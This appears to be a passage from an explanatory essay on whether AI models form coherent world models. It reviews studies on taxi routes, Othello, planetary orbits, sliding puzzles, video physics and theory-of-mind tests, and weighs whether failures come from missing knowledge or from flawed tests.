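These findings may not apply to every model. The smaller Llama 3 treats each whole number up to 1,000 as one token, so it has no separate digits to work through. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that a model that reads digits individually might learn something closer to the column method taught in school. The models also had to answer immediately, while a current reasoning model can write out the steps first.

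### Good directions from a bad map

A model that works from local rules may predict the next step very well and still lack a coherent picture of the whole. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a variation on Connect 4. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, so a test that counted legal moves would make it appear to have mastered the rules.

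For a more realistic test, Vafa and colleagues trained models on taxi journeys in Manhattan. Each journey was a line of text with a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "east" and "north". The models never received a map. One model learned from the shortest routes between places, and another from routes that wandered at random.

The shortest-route model found the shortest possible route for 97% of journeys it had not seen before. A linear probe could read the taxi's current intersection from the model's activations 91% of the time. The researchers then introduced detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with a different legal one that still left a way to reach the destination. The table shows the percentage of journeys that remained valid.

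| Training routes | No detours | 1% chance of a detour at each turn | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Random routes | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

A driver who knew the streets would plan a new route after a wrong turn. The probe's success had not indicated that the shortest-route model would fail to do this. The model had apparently learned which turns usually follow one another on efficient journeys, and a detour put it on a kind of journey it had never seen.

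Vafa and colleagues also tested whether a model treats the same situation the same way regardless of how it arose. For example, two taxis at the same intersection with the same destination have the same legal routes ahead of them. On this test, where 1 is a perfect score, the shortest-route model scored 0.10 and the random-route model scored 0.50.

When the researchers reconstructed a map from the random-route model's directions, some streets had impossible orientations or passed over others. Scattered mistakes alone did not explain this, because when the researchers added errors to correct directions at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real Manhattan.

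Yet the random-route model handled detours very well, so a badly distorted map does not always lead to failure. The variety of its training journeys seems to have helped. The comparison is uneven, because this model was also larger and trained on about 30 times as many journeys. But an equally large model trained on 31 million slightly varied shortest routes also did badly on detours, so the kind of journey probably mattered more than the size of the model.

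The same study found a similar inconsistency in GPT-4 on puzzles about three people and three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers for the two sets when asked which further statements could be true. Its consistency score was only 0.21. GPT-4 is an old model, so this result is weak evidence about current ones.

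### An easy board that a good player cannot solve

For *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small language model from scratch on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. The training data were a million solutions by a conventional program, each listing the starting board and then the moves.

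The trained model solved 99.9% of randomly scrambled boards. It could not have memorised them, because the puzzle has over ten trillion arrangements and Bhatia tested it on new ones. But when he gave it a board that was one move from being solved, it made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It failed in the same way on a board that was already solved. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

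Bhatia's explanation is that random boards are almost never easy. Only about one in three million can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, so a million random boards probably included none, and in that sense the easy board was unfamiliar.

In another sense, a board one move from solved was very familiar, because every complete solution in the training data passes through one. The model almost always finishes correctly from such a board when it has played its way there, but it fails when the identical position is the starting board. The correct move depends only on where the tiles are, so a model that used one consistent representation of the board would treat the two cases alike. Like the taxi model, Bhatia's model seems to have learned what to do after certain sequences of moves.

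### Planets, ellipses and gravity

Physics provides a clear test of whether a predictor has found the law behind its data. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their paths. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on mass and distance, and his law applies to much more than planets. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model with a language-model architecture, trained on simulated orbits, would only predict paths, as Kepler did, or also learn the underlying law, as Newton did.

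Researchers trained a model that accurately predicted the paths of planets, even in solar systems it hadn't seen. They then trained it briefly on a new task, stating the gravitational force on a planet at each point. The forces it gave were badly wrong, although a model that had learned Newton's law should have needed few examples, because the force follows from the masses and the distance. The researchers used a program to find the formula that best fitted the model's answers, and got a different nonsensical law for each sample of solar systems. They concluded that the model had pieced together separate rules for separate cases.

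Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame much of this on how the orbit study presented the data. The study divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so at the start of training, neighbouring positions were as unrelated as positions on opposite sides of the solar system. The model had to learn which positions were close together, and it learned this poorly. Its internal representation showed a circular orbit as four fuzzy clumps. Without accurate distances, the model could hardly calculate a force that depends on distance.

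Liu and colleagues trained new models on ordinary numerical coordinates, adding random noise so that small errors wouldn't build up. They then used linear probes to look for Kepler's and Newton's quantities. The results depended on how many past positions the model could use.

| Positions available | Fit for the shape of the ellipse | Fit for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
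| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

A fit of 1 is perfect. With a long history, the model represented the ellipse almost exactly. With two positions, it represented the force almost exactly. The reason becomes clearer from a standard approximation for a moving object:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, so the model only has to work out the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A model given just two positions almost has to calculate it, but a model given 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them, as Kepler did, and follow the curve. The longer history also gave more accurate predictions, so training for accuracy alone would have favoured Kepler's method.

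This reply shows that the same general architecture can represent a physical force, and that avoidable choices partly caused the original failure. It doesn't fully answer the orbit study. Liu and colleagues looked for the force with probes but did not test whether their model could use it in a new task. Their setup was also simpler, with the same gravitational strength in every orbit, so the force depended only on the planet's position. And they chose the two-position limit because they already knew what Newton's law requires.

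### Boards recovered from Othello moves

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from the board game Othello. In 2023, Kenneth Li and others trained models to predict the next move from written records of games. According to the taxi study, the models nearly always predicted legal moves, and a probe could recover the state of the board from their activations. This is hard to explain if a model has learned only which moves tend to follow which. Discs change colour during play, so a list of moves doesn't show which squares each player holds, and the network must have computed this from the moves.

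Later tests gave more mixed results. The original work included one model trained on championship games and another on artificial games, and the two looked about equally good. Vafa and colleagues applied the tests from their taxi study to both. The championship model usually failed to recognise that two openings had led to the same board, and it broke down as soon as they forced it to make unexpected moves. The model trained on artificial games passed their tests and played almost perfectly after the same kind of interference. As in the taxi study, the model with more varied training data behaved more coherently.

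In the orbit study, Vafa and colleagues also tested whether Othello models rely on the board when they learn a new task. They gave the models small sets of examples in which the answer depended on the board, then checked how the models extended the pattern to other games. The models tended to group boards by their legal next moves and overlook other differences. This is a natural result of the training, because the models had only ever had to predict legal moves. Nikankin and colleagues also cite a 2024 analysis that found that an Othello model picks its moves using many separate heuristics.

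The results of probes for the board also depend on how the researcher describes the squares. The orbit study notes that probing for the colours on a standard board gives different results from probing for a board that flips with each player's turn. A poor score may therefore mean that the researcher's description differs from the one the network uses.

### Whether a partial world model differs from many rules

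Some of this dispute is about what "world model" means. In the orbit study, a world model is a set of possible states and a way of assigning every input to one of them. A system has learned the world model if it gives matching answers for inputs in the same state and can tell different states apart. Under that definition, a world model could be made entirely of local rules. If the rules together handled every subtraction correctly, their output would be indistinguishable from subtraction. Systems could also learn a world model to different degrees, as the random-route taxi model does with its score of 0.50.

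Liu and colleagues argue that accurate prediction is necessary for a world model but not sufficient, and that scientific understanding also requires the mechanism that produces the data. Their long-history model would not meet this standard, even though it predicts orbits better than the short-history one. They suggest that only a model of the mechanism can be trusted in cases completely unlike its training data, but they call this speculation and don't test it.

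The car-wash sweep raises the same question in a simpler form. Adding log-odds is a good way to combine independent pieces of evidence, but the car's absence makes walking useless, rather than just counting as evidence against it. If the constraint's effect were −50 instead of −3, the model would answer "drive" at any realistic distance, and nobody could tell from those answers whether it was enforcing the constraint or adding log-odds.

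The two kinds of model do differ when one fact changes and several answers depend on it. Suppose the user left the car at the car wash last night. Walking there is now sensible, the user has to bring the keys, and the user can drive home. A model that represents the car's location can get all three answers by updating that one fact. A model with separate rules needs a rule for each question that accounts for the new location, so it may get one answer right and another wrong. Claude Opus 4.5's advice to walk to the car wash and then drive the car through it looks like this kind of mistake. Asking several linked questions about one situation would be a better test than asking the same question many times.

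The taxi, orbit, Othello and puzzle models also differ greatly from a chat assistant. Each was trained on a single kind of sequence and had to produce the next item without writing out intermediate steps. They show that a system can predict extremely well without a coherent model of its subject, but not how often this happens in systems trained on most of the web. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success on new planning problems with meaningless names is hard to reconcile with rules that work only in familiar settings, because a valid plan requires tracking every object through a long series of moves.

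Written reasoning may account for some of that success. A model that writes down each block's position after every move can look it up in its own text instead of needing a reliable internal representation, and then it needs only a local rule to choose the next move.

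## The view that text alone cannot teach physical reasoning

Writing out intermediate steps helps only if the model has the facts those steps need. According to the fourth explanation, models trained on text often lack these facts because people learn much of what they know about objects by watching and handling them, and rarely write it down. On this view, more text won't fill the gaps.

The best-known defender of this view is Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks. In a 2022 interview, he gave the example of pushing a table with an object on it. Anyone can tell that the object will move too. "There's no text in the world, I believe, that explains this," he said, and he predicted that even a "GPT 5000" would never learn it. He thought cats know it because they learn how things behave by observing them. He hoped that a system trained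 to predict what happens next in videos would pick up the same common sense. He also thought the system would have to take actions and see the results to learn what its actions cause.

### The object on the table

By 2023, models such as GPT-4 were answering LeCun's question correctly, which counts against his prediction as he stated it. Many sentences imply why the object moves, even if none explains it. People write about bumping a table and spilling the coffee, or carrying a tray of drinks across a room, and a model can combine such remarks.

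One correct answer couldn't settle the larger dispute, though. A transcript of the interview soon appeared online, so after 2022 there was a text that explained the example. *My Bet*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, addresses this problem in a parallel case. Its author gave a later version of GPT-3 the exact questions that Marcus had used against GPT-2. He also tried a similar new example each time, in case OpenAI had added the published ones by hand, and concluded that it hadn't.

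LeCun's more general reply, in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, is that developers train models on expert answers to common questions, but "there's always a long tail" of questions they haven't covered. A system that seemed very clever then appears not to know something basic, because nobody trained it on that version of the question. On this account, a right answer to the question about the table shows only that the model can answer that question. An optimist can likewise give little weight to a wrong answer, since the next model may get it right.

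A minimal pair would be more informative. In one version a lamp stands on the table, and in the other it hangs from the ceiling just above the table. A model that had only learned to predict that the lamp moves with the table would get the second version wrong.

### How much a child sees

LeCun also argues from the amount of data. In the version that Gamble reports in *AI for the Real World*, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and each eye sends the brain about a million bytes per second. That comes to

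16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes,

roughly as much as all the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person 400,000 years to read.

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun had earlier estimated that a child's eyes send 20 million bytes per second, which adds up to 10¹⁵ bytes by the age of four. That was fifty times the 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text he compared it with. In the newer estimate the two amounts are about equal, so the quantity of data no longer explains why the child understands tables better.

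The remaining claim is about the kind of information, which bytes don't measure. Most of what the eyes send is repetitive, because a room looks much the same from one second to the next. Children born blind receive none of these bytes, but they also learn, through touch and movement, that a moving table carries what is on it. This fits LeCun's point about acting but not his calculation from bytes.

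LeCun told Gamble that language models work well for programming and mathematics, where most of the reasoning is symbol manipulation, but are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of actions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's planning results are evidence against the second claim, though LeCun could answer that planning with every rule stated is more like mathematics than like moving furniture.

LeCun's alternative is the *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA. If someone lets go of a pen balanced upright on their hand, an observer can predict that it will fall but not in which direction. A system trained to predict every pixel of the next video frame must still predict a direction. A JEPA system instead converts the video into a more abstract representation, which can leave out unpredictable details, and makes its predictions in that representation. LeCun has founded a company,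 AMI Labs, to build such systems, so he has both a commercial and a scientific interest in the argument.

### Abilities that leave little trace in behaviour

In *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026), Mineault, Griffiths and Escola propose that training data lacks a different kind of information, about brain functions that shape what people do but are hard to infer from their behavior. The title refers to these functions. Written advice, for example, seldom records which facts the writer considered and dismissed, or how the writer noticed a mistake, so a model trained on it learns from the result with little access to the process. The functions include common sense, of which intuitive physics is a part, and the abilities to monitor one's own work and give up a failing strategy.

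The main example is a programming task. The researchers asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, ten times each, for a web page where users could practise three chess positions with a checkmate in one move. The models could write good code for the board and its draggable pieces, but none completed the task reliably. The most common fault was an impossible chess position. In one, it was White's turn although Black was already in check. The program had loaded a chess library that could have caught the error. When the researchers gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, several rounds of feedback, it kept using the same approach.

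Mineault and colleagues contrast JEPA with their own remedy, which would keep today's architectures and add new training data, such as eye movements, recordings of people thinking aloud, and brain activity. The two proposals differ on what a system can learn from video. LeCun expects footage of falling cups to teach a system how cups fall. But footage of a person running errands is only another record of behaviour and leaves out how the person decided what mattered.

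The car-wash error fits this second account somewhat better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could explain that the car had to be at the car wash once Jo asked a leading question, so it lacked the habit of checking rather than the knowledge. But nobody has tested the remedy yet. Mineault and colleagues suggest about 500 hours of data as a first milestone, and they accept that ordinary AI research may remove the unevenness before neuroscience can help.

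### Videos of coins, straws and play dough

If language models fail because they lack physical experience, models trained on images or video should be less brittle. Most tests of this prediction use *vision-language models*, multimodal models that answer in words. These tests are a poor check on LeCun's own theory, because he has a low opinion of the usual method of cutting images into pieces and treating the pieces like words, but they do check the simpler idea that pictures supply what text leaves out.

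Children eventually learn that pouring water into a taller glass doesn't change the amount, a principle psychologists call *conservation*. In *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on conservation with 192 videos in which the number, length, volume or size of something stays the same while its appearance changes. Each video has a partner, filmed in the same setting, in which the quantity changes. The models received 3 to 16 frames and chose from three answers, "same" and two that described a difference.

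Six people who answered a sample of the questions got 98% right. The 112 models scored from about 20% to 69%, compared with 33% for guessing. Models that did better when the quantity stayed the same tended to do worse when it changed, with a correlation of −0.51. Most models tended to answer "same" whatever the video showed.

The share of pairs with both answers right is more informative. On this measure, 82 of the 112 models scored below 10%, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro, Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored above 33%. The paper treats 33% as chance, but a model that guessed each answer independently would get both right one time in nine, or 11%. Most models scored below 11% because they tended to answer "same".

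The researchers then replaced every frame with a blank white image for 62 of the models. Where a model had answered "same" to the real frames, it did so again 85.7% of the time. Where it had given one of the other two answers, it switched to "same" 71.5% or 75.4% of the time. The paper compares the 85.7% with an accuracy of about 60% on the real conservation videos, which is not quite a fair comparison, because the 85.7% leaves out answers that were originally different. Including them gives roughly

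0.60 × 85.7% + 0.40 × 73.5% ≈ 81%.

The models did better on the conservation questions without visual information. The wording alone suggests the answer "same", presumably because written discussions of pouring water between glasses nearly always say that the amount stays the same. When shown the real frames, the models followed this habit less consistently but had no reliable method to replace it.

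Giving the models more video frames didn't consistently help, and neither did adding a definition of conservation to the question. Model size predicted almost none of the variation in performance on the conservation videos and about a quarter of it on the videos paired with them. Cosmos Reason, a model with extra training on physical common sense, failed in much the same way. But the three best models all date from 2025, and the results don't show how newer ones would do.

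### Right answers without the right observations

A model could fail such tests because it can't recognize what is happening or because it can't predict what will follow. Bagdonaviciute and Vineet (2025), in *Physics Knowledge in Frontier Models*, tried to separate these causes in GPT-4o, o1 and four small open models. The main question was whether a moving object in a video would reach its goal. Three more questions about the same video checked whether the model had identified the moving object, the goal, and anything hidden or easily missed that affected the motion, such as a hole in a wall. Two others tested its predictions of movement and its understanding of the spatial layout.

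Doing well on the extra perception and physics questions made little difference to accuracy on the main question. GPT-4o answered the main question correctly 56.0% of the time when it had passed all three perception questions and 54.4% when it had failed at least one. The gap for the physics questions was almost as small. Bagdonaviciute and Vineet conclude that models often succeed by using shortcuts, without properly understanding the scene.

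Luck is a simpler explanation for much of this. The main question has two possible answers, so a model that worked out the answer for 10% of the videos and guessed on the rest would score 55%, about what GPT-4o scored. More than four-fifths of its correct answers would then be lucky guesses, which would hardly depend on whether it had identified the objects. o1 showed the clearest relationship, getting 60.1% right when it passed both physics questions and 48.6% when it didn't.

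### Surprise at impossible events

Infants can't answer questions, so developmental psychologists show them a possible scene and an impossible one, such as a ball rolling through a wall, and look for signs of surprise. This *violation-of-expectation* test also suits video models, because researchers can measure how far a video departs from the model's predictions. The model passes if its error is larger for the impossible version.

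Quentin Garrido, LeCun and other researchers ran the test on V-JEPA, a video model that Meta built on LeCun's principle. According to The Decoder, it was good at recognising that objects continue to exist when hidden, move along continuous paths and keep their shape. The multimodal language models Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2-VL-72B did little better than chance. V-JEPA needed only 128 hours of video to learn the basic concepts, which is less than 1% of the waking hours in LeCun's calculation.

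LeCun's best evidence is that V-JEPA, a small model, learned from video something that much larger language models of the time could not reliably report. The comparison is uneven, though, because the language models had to answer in words, while V-JEPA only had to produce a larger error on one video than on a nearly identical one. Working out which objects an errand requires also takes much more than detecting that a ball has vanished.

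*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) examines the internal layers of V-JEPA's successor, V-JEPA 2. The study used pairs of videos from IntPhys, one of the benchmarks used to test V-JEPA, in which the possible and impossible versions diverge at a single frame. Linear probes on the early layers barely distinguished the two versions. About a third of the way through the network, probe accuracy rose sharply to between 85% and 95%. Probe accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the information.

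The largest version of VideoMAE-v2 made a similar jump, although it was trained to fill in missing pixels, which LeCun considers a mistake. The smaller versions showed no dependable jump. Training on video therefore seems to matter, but these results don't show that a model must predict abstract representations rather than pixels.

Joseph and colleagues' findings on V-JEPA 2, a model trained on video, also give little support to the idea that video produces one coherent model of the physical world. If V-JEPA 2 had such a model, it should use the same information about an object's direction of motion both to report the direction and to detect an impossible path. Instead, the network represents the two judgements in almost entirely separate ways. Interfering with one set of components harmed both, so they share some machinery, but overall the network resembles a collection of solutions to separate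 tasks. Joseph and colleagues also cite earlier work in which video models proved brittle on IntPhys and its successor, IntPhys 2, and failed to generalise in PHYRE, a set of puzzles in which the system has to act.

### Separating poor eyesight from missing knowledge

A vision-language model may fail because it misread the picture, or because it read the picture correctly but answered from patterns it learned from text. Neither fault would count against LeCun's theory. A model's failure would be evidence against the theory only if the model had learned from plenty of visual experience, saw the scene correctly, and was still just as brittle. The blank-image test is evidence that models use pictures poorly, as is the finding that example videos made little or no difference to Qwen2-VL's answers in Sreekumar and Boddeti's collision tests. Researchers can check for misreading by giving the model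 a correct description of the scene and seeing whether its answers improve.

Bourigault (2026), in *World Models in Words*, did this with textbook-style physics diagrams. Seven models had to state the initial situation, the change, the result and the answer, and a program checked the statements for physical inconsistencies, such as a net force that points right on an object that accelerates left. Bourigault then gave the models the correct initial situation and, in another condition, the correct change as well. The table shows the gains for five of the models, in percentage points.

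| Model | Correct answers | Share of these with an invalid description | Gain from the correct initial situation | Further gain from the correct change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76% | 18% | −9 | −13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | 24% | −7 | +1 |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 31% | +2 | +19 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52% | 35% | +8 | +20 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42% | 42% | +16 | +30 |

The program probably marked some valid descriptions as invalid, because when it rejected a stated change, human annotators agreed only about four times in five. Even so, a fair number of correct answers came with physically impossible descriptions.

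Misreading the diagram apparently caused few of GPT-4o's errors, since giving it a correct description of the starting point barely helped. Giving it the correct change helped a lot, but this result is less informative because saying what changes often comes close to giving the answer. The two strongest models did worse when given a correct starting point. Bourigault suggests that the supplied facts disrupted the models' own checks. The models may also have reasoned less, because the prompts that supplied the facts asked directly for an answer.

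Bourigault also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B further on pairs of descriptions, one valid and one with a single physical error. The share of its correct answers that came with invalid descriptions fell from 42% to 25%, while its accuracy rose by only two points. The written examples had made its descriptions more consistent, which counts against the view that text has nothing more to teach.

*Knowing Is Not Seeing. Limits of Physical Problem Solving in VLMs* tested people and models on 28 levels of a physics puzzle game designed for people, with the same number of attempts for both. People passed 61% of the levels within four attempts. No model solved more than 9 of the 28 without access to the code that represents the state of the game. When Gemini 3 Pro received that state as text, it solved 23 (82%).

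The main obstacle in these games was therefore getting the scene into a form the model could reason about. The text may have given Gemini an advantage over the players, such as exact positions to calculate with. But a list of objects and their properties should not have been enough if Gemini had lacked the necessary physical knowledge. GPT-4o's result may differ partly because of the pictures, since a labelled textbook diagram is easier to put into words than a game in which small distances matter.

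Gemini 3 Pro's developers also trained it on images and video, however, and some of its physical knowledge may come from those. Comparing it with another company's text-only model wouldn't isolate their effect, because the two models would also differ in size, training text and later training. A direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models on the same text, adding video for only one, and then give both the car wash and gift card problems in words. If LeCun is right, the model trained with video should have higher selectivity.

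## The view that many failures come from the test

Gemini 3 Pro solved most levels of the physics puzzle game only when it received them as text. A researcher who tested it only with pictures might have concluded that it knew little physics. According to the fifth explanation, such mistakes are common, and a wrong answer shows that a model lacks an ability only if the question is clear, the format lets a capable model answer correctly, and people pass the same test.

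Li and colleagues found tests of hidden constraints that did not meet these conditions. The problems included the doubtful scenario about pool bleach and the grader that marked correct answers wrong.

### Competence and performance

Linguists call what someone knows their *competence* and what they do on a particular occasion their *performance*. A native English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed" still knows the past tense of "swim". Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers should make the same distinction for machines. He writes mainly about image recognition, but he takes his method from research on infants and animals.

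Babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, rather than because they know nothing about gravity. When psychologists removed this obstacle by having them watch staged scenes, the babies looked longer at objects that floated without support, revealing their knowledge of gravity.

The same method can confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but their vocal tracts may be the reason. Researchers therefore taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky, who lived with a human family. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Because signing removes the obvious obstacle, Firestone considers it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the ability.

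Hu and Frank (2024) applied this idea to text in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. *Task demands* are difficulties unrelated to the ability being tested. In one of the paper's problems, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. Hu and Frank either had the model write its answer, which is more demanding, or compared the probabilities it gave to the correct and tempting answers. Models did better in the less demanding formats, and the gap was largest for models with fewer parameters and less training.

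Guessing could produce part of this gap. A model that guesses will be right half the time when there are two options but almost never when it has to write a price, and weak models presumably guess more. Hu and Frank's grammar test avoids this problem because both of its formats involve two choices. In one, the model states which of two sentences is more grammatical, and in the other, the researchers check which sentence it gives a higher probability.

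Li and colleagues' distance test used the same kind of less demanding comparison, but most of the models still favoured walking to a nearby car wash. In that format the model doesn't have to write anything, but it also has no chance to reason. The lack of reasoning may have been the greater obstacle, since reasoning made such a difference to Grok-4.1.

### What 10,000 people chose

Wunderlich wrote that any human "instinctively knows" to drive to the car wash. A company called Rapidata tested this by asking 10,000 people the question, with the same two options and no further context, and 71.5% chose "drive". *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term *anthropofabulation* for scoring other minds against an inflated idea of human ability, and Wunderlich's remark was an example.

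With this many respondents, the margin of sampling error is under one percentage point, so a large minority really did choose "walk". Only seven of the 53 models scored above 71.5% over their ten runs.

Wunderlich adds that GPT-5, with seven correct answers out of ten, was about as reliable as the average person. But GPT-5's score describes one system whose answer varies. Each person presumably answered once, so the human score could mean that seven people in ten would always choose "drive" and the rest never would, or that everyone sometimes answers wrongly. Asking the same people several times would help to distinguish these cases, but people remember earlier questions and, as *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* notes, they get tired, unlike algorithms.

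Some respondents were probably careless, since Wunderlich describes them as having "two buttons and no time to think". But random tapping alone would explain the result only if 57% of respondents did it, assuming that everyone else chose "drive" and that half of the random taps also landed on "drive". More likely, many people read quickly, noticed the short distance and didn't think about the car. They would then have made the same error as the models, which had to give a reason with every answer.

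The wording may also be at fault. IBM's article quotes a social media user who called the question a "stupid and unclear example". The question doesn't specify where the car is, and someone who asks whether to walk seems to assume that walking would work. Some people thought a model should ask why the user is going to the car wash. Chris Hay and his IBM colleague Marina Danilevsky replied that constant questions would irritate users.

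If ambiguity had caused the models' errors, the models should have mentioned another interpretation in their reasons, such as a car that was already at the car wash. Instead, they justified most wrong answers with reasons such as fuel and parking. The human answers are harder to interpret because people only pressed a button and gave no reasons. A wrong answer could come from someone who imagined the car already at the car wash or from someone who forgot about the car.

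IBM's article also describes a puzzle with deliberately misleading wording. Phil Nguyen, who makes comic videos about chatbots, told several of them that a friend had given him a cup with a sealed top and an open bottom. The cup is simply upside down, but the chatbots told him he couldn't drink from it. The wording could excuse that answer, but it can't excuse ChatGPT for still calling the cup unusable after receiving a photo of it. After Nguyen turned the cup over on camera, ChatGPT suggested that it must be reversible. This is only an anecdote, but it shows that one can test whether ambiguous wording explains a failure by clearing up the ambiguity and asking again.

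### Belief and logic

People also reason less well when a problem conflicts with what they believe. Psychologists call this a *content effect*. In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) compared people with several older models, including GPT-3.5. They wrote new problems so that the models could not have seen them in training.

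In one kind of problem, the task is to judge whether an argument is valid. Suppose all students read, and some readers are professors. It doesn't follow that some students are professors, because the professors who read may not be students. People usually reject this argument. But many accept the same argument when "are professors" becomes "write essays", because the conclusion is believable. In an earlier experiment that Lampinen and colleagues cite, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time. The models had a similar bias.

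Another problem, the Wason selection task, uses four cards marked D, F, 3 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to choose which two cards to turn over to check the rule that every D has a 3 on the back. The answer is D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break the rule. Most people pick D but overlook the 7, and many choose the 3 instead. Even academic mathematicians got this abstract version right less than half the time in one study. People do much better when the rule is that drinkers of alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16". The larger models generally did better than people on this task and made different errors.

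The belief that short trips are for walking could interfere with the car-wash answer in the same way, which would make the error look less specific to machines. But Lampinen and colleagues also included a much easier task, which asks, for example, whether seas are bigger or smaller than puddles if puddles are bigger than seas. People and models both answered accurately, and the content made little difference. It had strong effects only on problems that are hard regardless of content.

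The car-wash question takes only one step, so it seems closer to the puddle question than to the Wason task. But it may matter that the reader has to infer that the car must be at the car wash, whereas the puddle question includes its premise.

### A transparent bag of popcorn

Researchers have argued unusually carefully about altered wording in tests of *theory of mind*, the ability to track other people's beliefs, desires and other mental states. In 2023, Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 passed standard tests of this ability about as well as nine-year-old children.

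In one of Kosinski's stories, a bag contains popcorn but has a label that reads "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before and can't see inside, but she reads the label. Asked what Sam believes is in the bag, GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 99%. "Chocolate" is correct because the label is her only evidence.

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed the stories so that Sam had no reason to believe the label. The model's answer hardly moved:

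| Change to the story | Probability of "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| The bag is made of transparent plastic | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend she believes has told her it holds popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

In another story, Mark moves John's cat from a basket to a box while John is away. Kosinski had asked where John thinks the cat is. Ullman asked where Mark thinks it is, and GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability to the basket, although Mark had just taken the cat out of it.

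Ullman argues that such failures should outweigh a high average score. Suppose a machine correctly answers a hundred questions like 5 × 5 and then completely fails 213 × 261. It would be wrong to conclude that the machine is 99% of the way to multiplication, because the failure suggests that it has memorised a table. The analogy is good, but it also supports the view that the test can cause the failure, since many people who know how to multiply would get 213 × 261 wrong without pencil and paper. The failure shows that the machine lacks a method only if it had the equivalent of paper.

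An error in the first version of Ullman's paper shows how delicate these tests can be. That version reported that GPT-3.5 also failed a second question about the transparent bag, concerning what Sam loves eating. The prompt had an extra space before one sentence. Removing it made "popcorn" the more probable answer.

Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, looked for the step where the models went wrong. They took 14 stories about transparent containers and added small pieces of information, each supplying an inference that a model might have missed. The models had to say whether the character loves the food in the container or the food named on the label, and they answered each version 20 times.

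| Added or changed wording | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 20% |
| "See-through" instead of "transparent" | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside | 19% | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She looks, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| She reads, looks and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| She reads, looks and recognises what the label says | not tested | 27% |
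| She reads, looks and visualises what is inside | not tested | 56% |

Explaining the word "transparent" made no difference. GPT-4 improved greatly when the story stated that the character recognises the contents. The extra length can't explain the improvement, because GPT-4 scored only 27% with the nearly identical sentence about the label. Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 does more than match the story to familiar ones, but that its theory of mind is less robust than a person's.

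Their result doesn't rule out that the model is partly at fault. A story that says the character recognises the popcorn almost gives the answer away, and Pi and colleagues accept that inferring recognition from looking is arguably a crucial part of theory of mind. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, describes the missing steps as implications of a world model. Knowing what someone can see through clear plastic is as much physical knowledge as psychological.

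A 2024 study by Strachan and others, which Pi and colleagues mention, better supports the case for blaming the test. It found that people also did relatively badly on the transparent version. A reader may assume that a story mentions a label because the label matters. If people make the same error, a model's error can't show that it lacks an ability they have. Both models in the SCALPEL study date from 2023, so their scores are out of date.

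### Towers, boats and output limits

A larger dispute began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *N* disks takes 2^*N* − 1 moves, so five disks take 31 moves and eight take 255. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is present.

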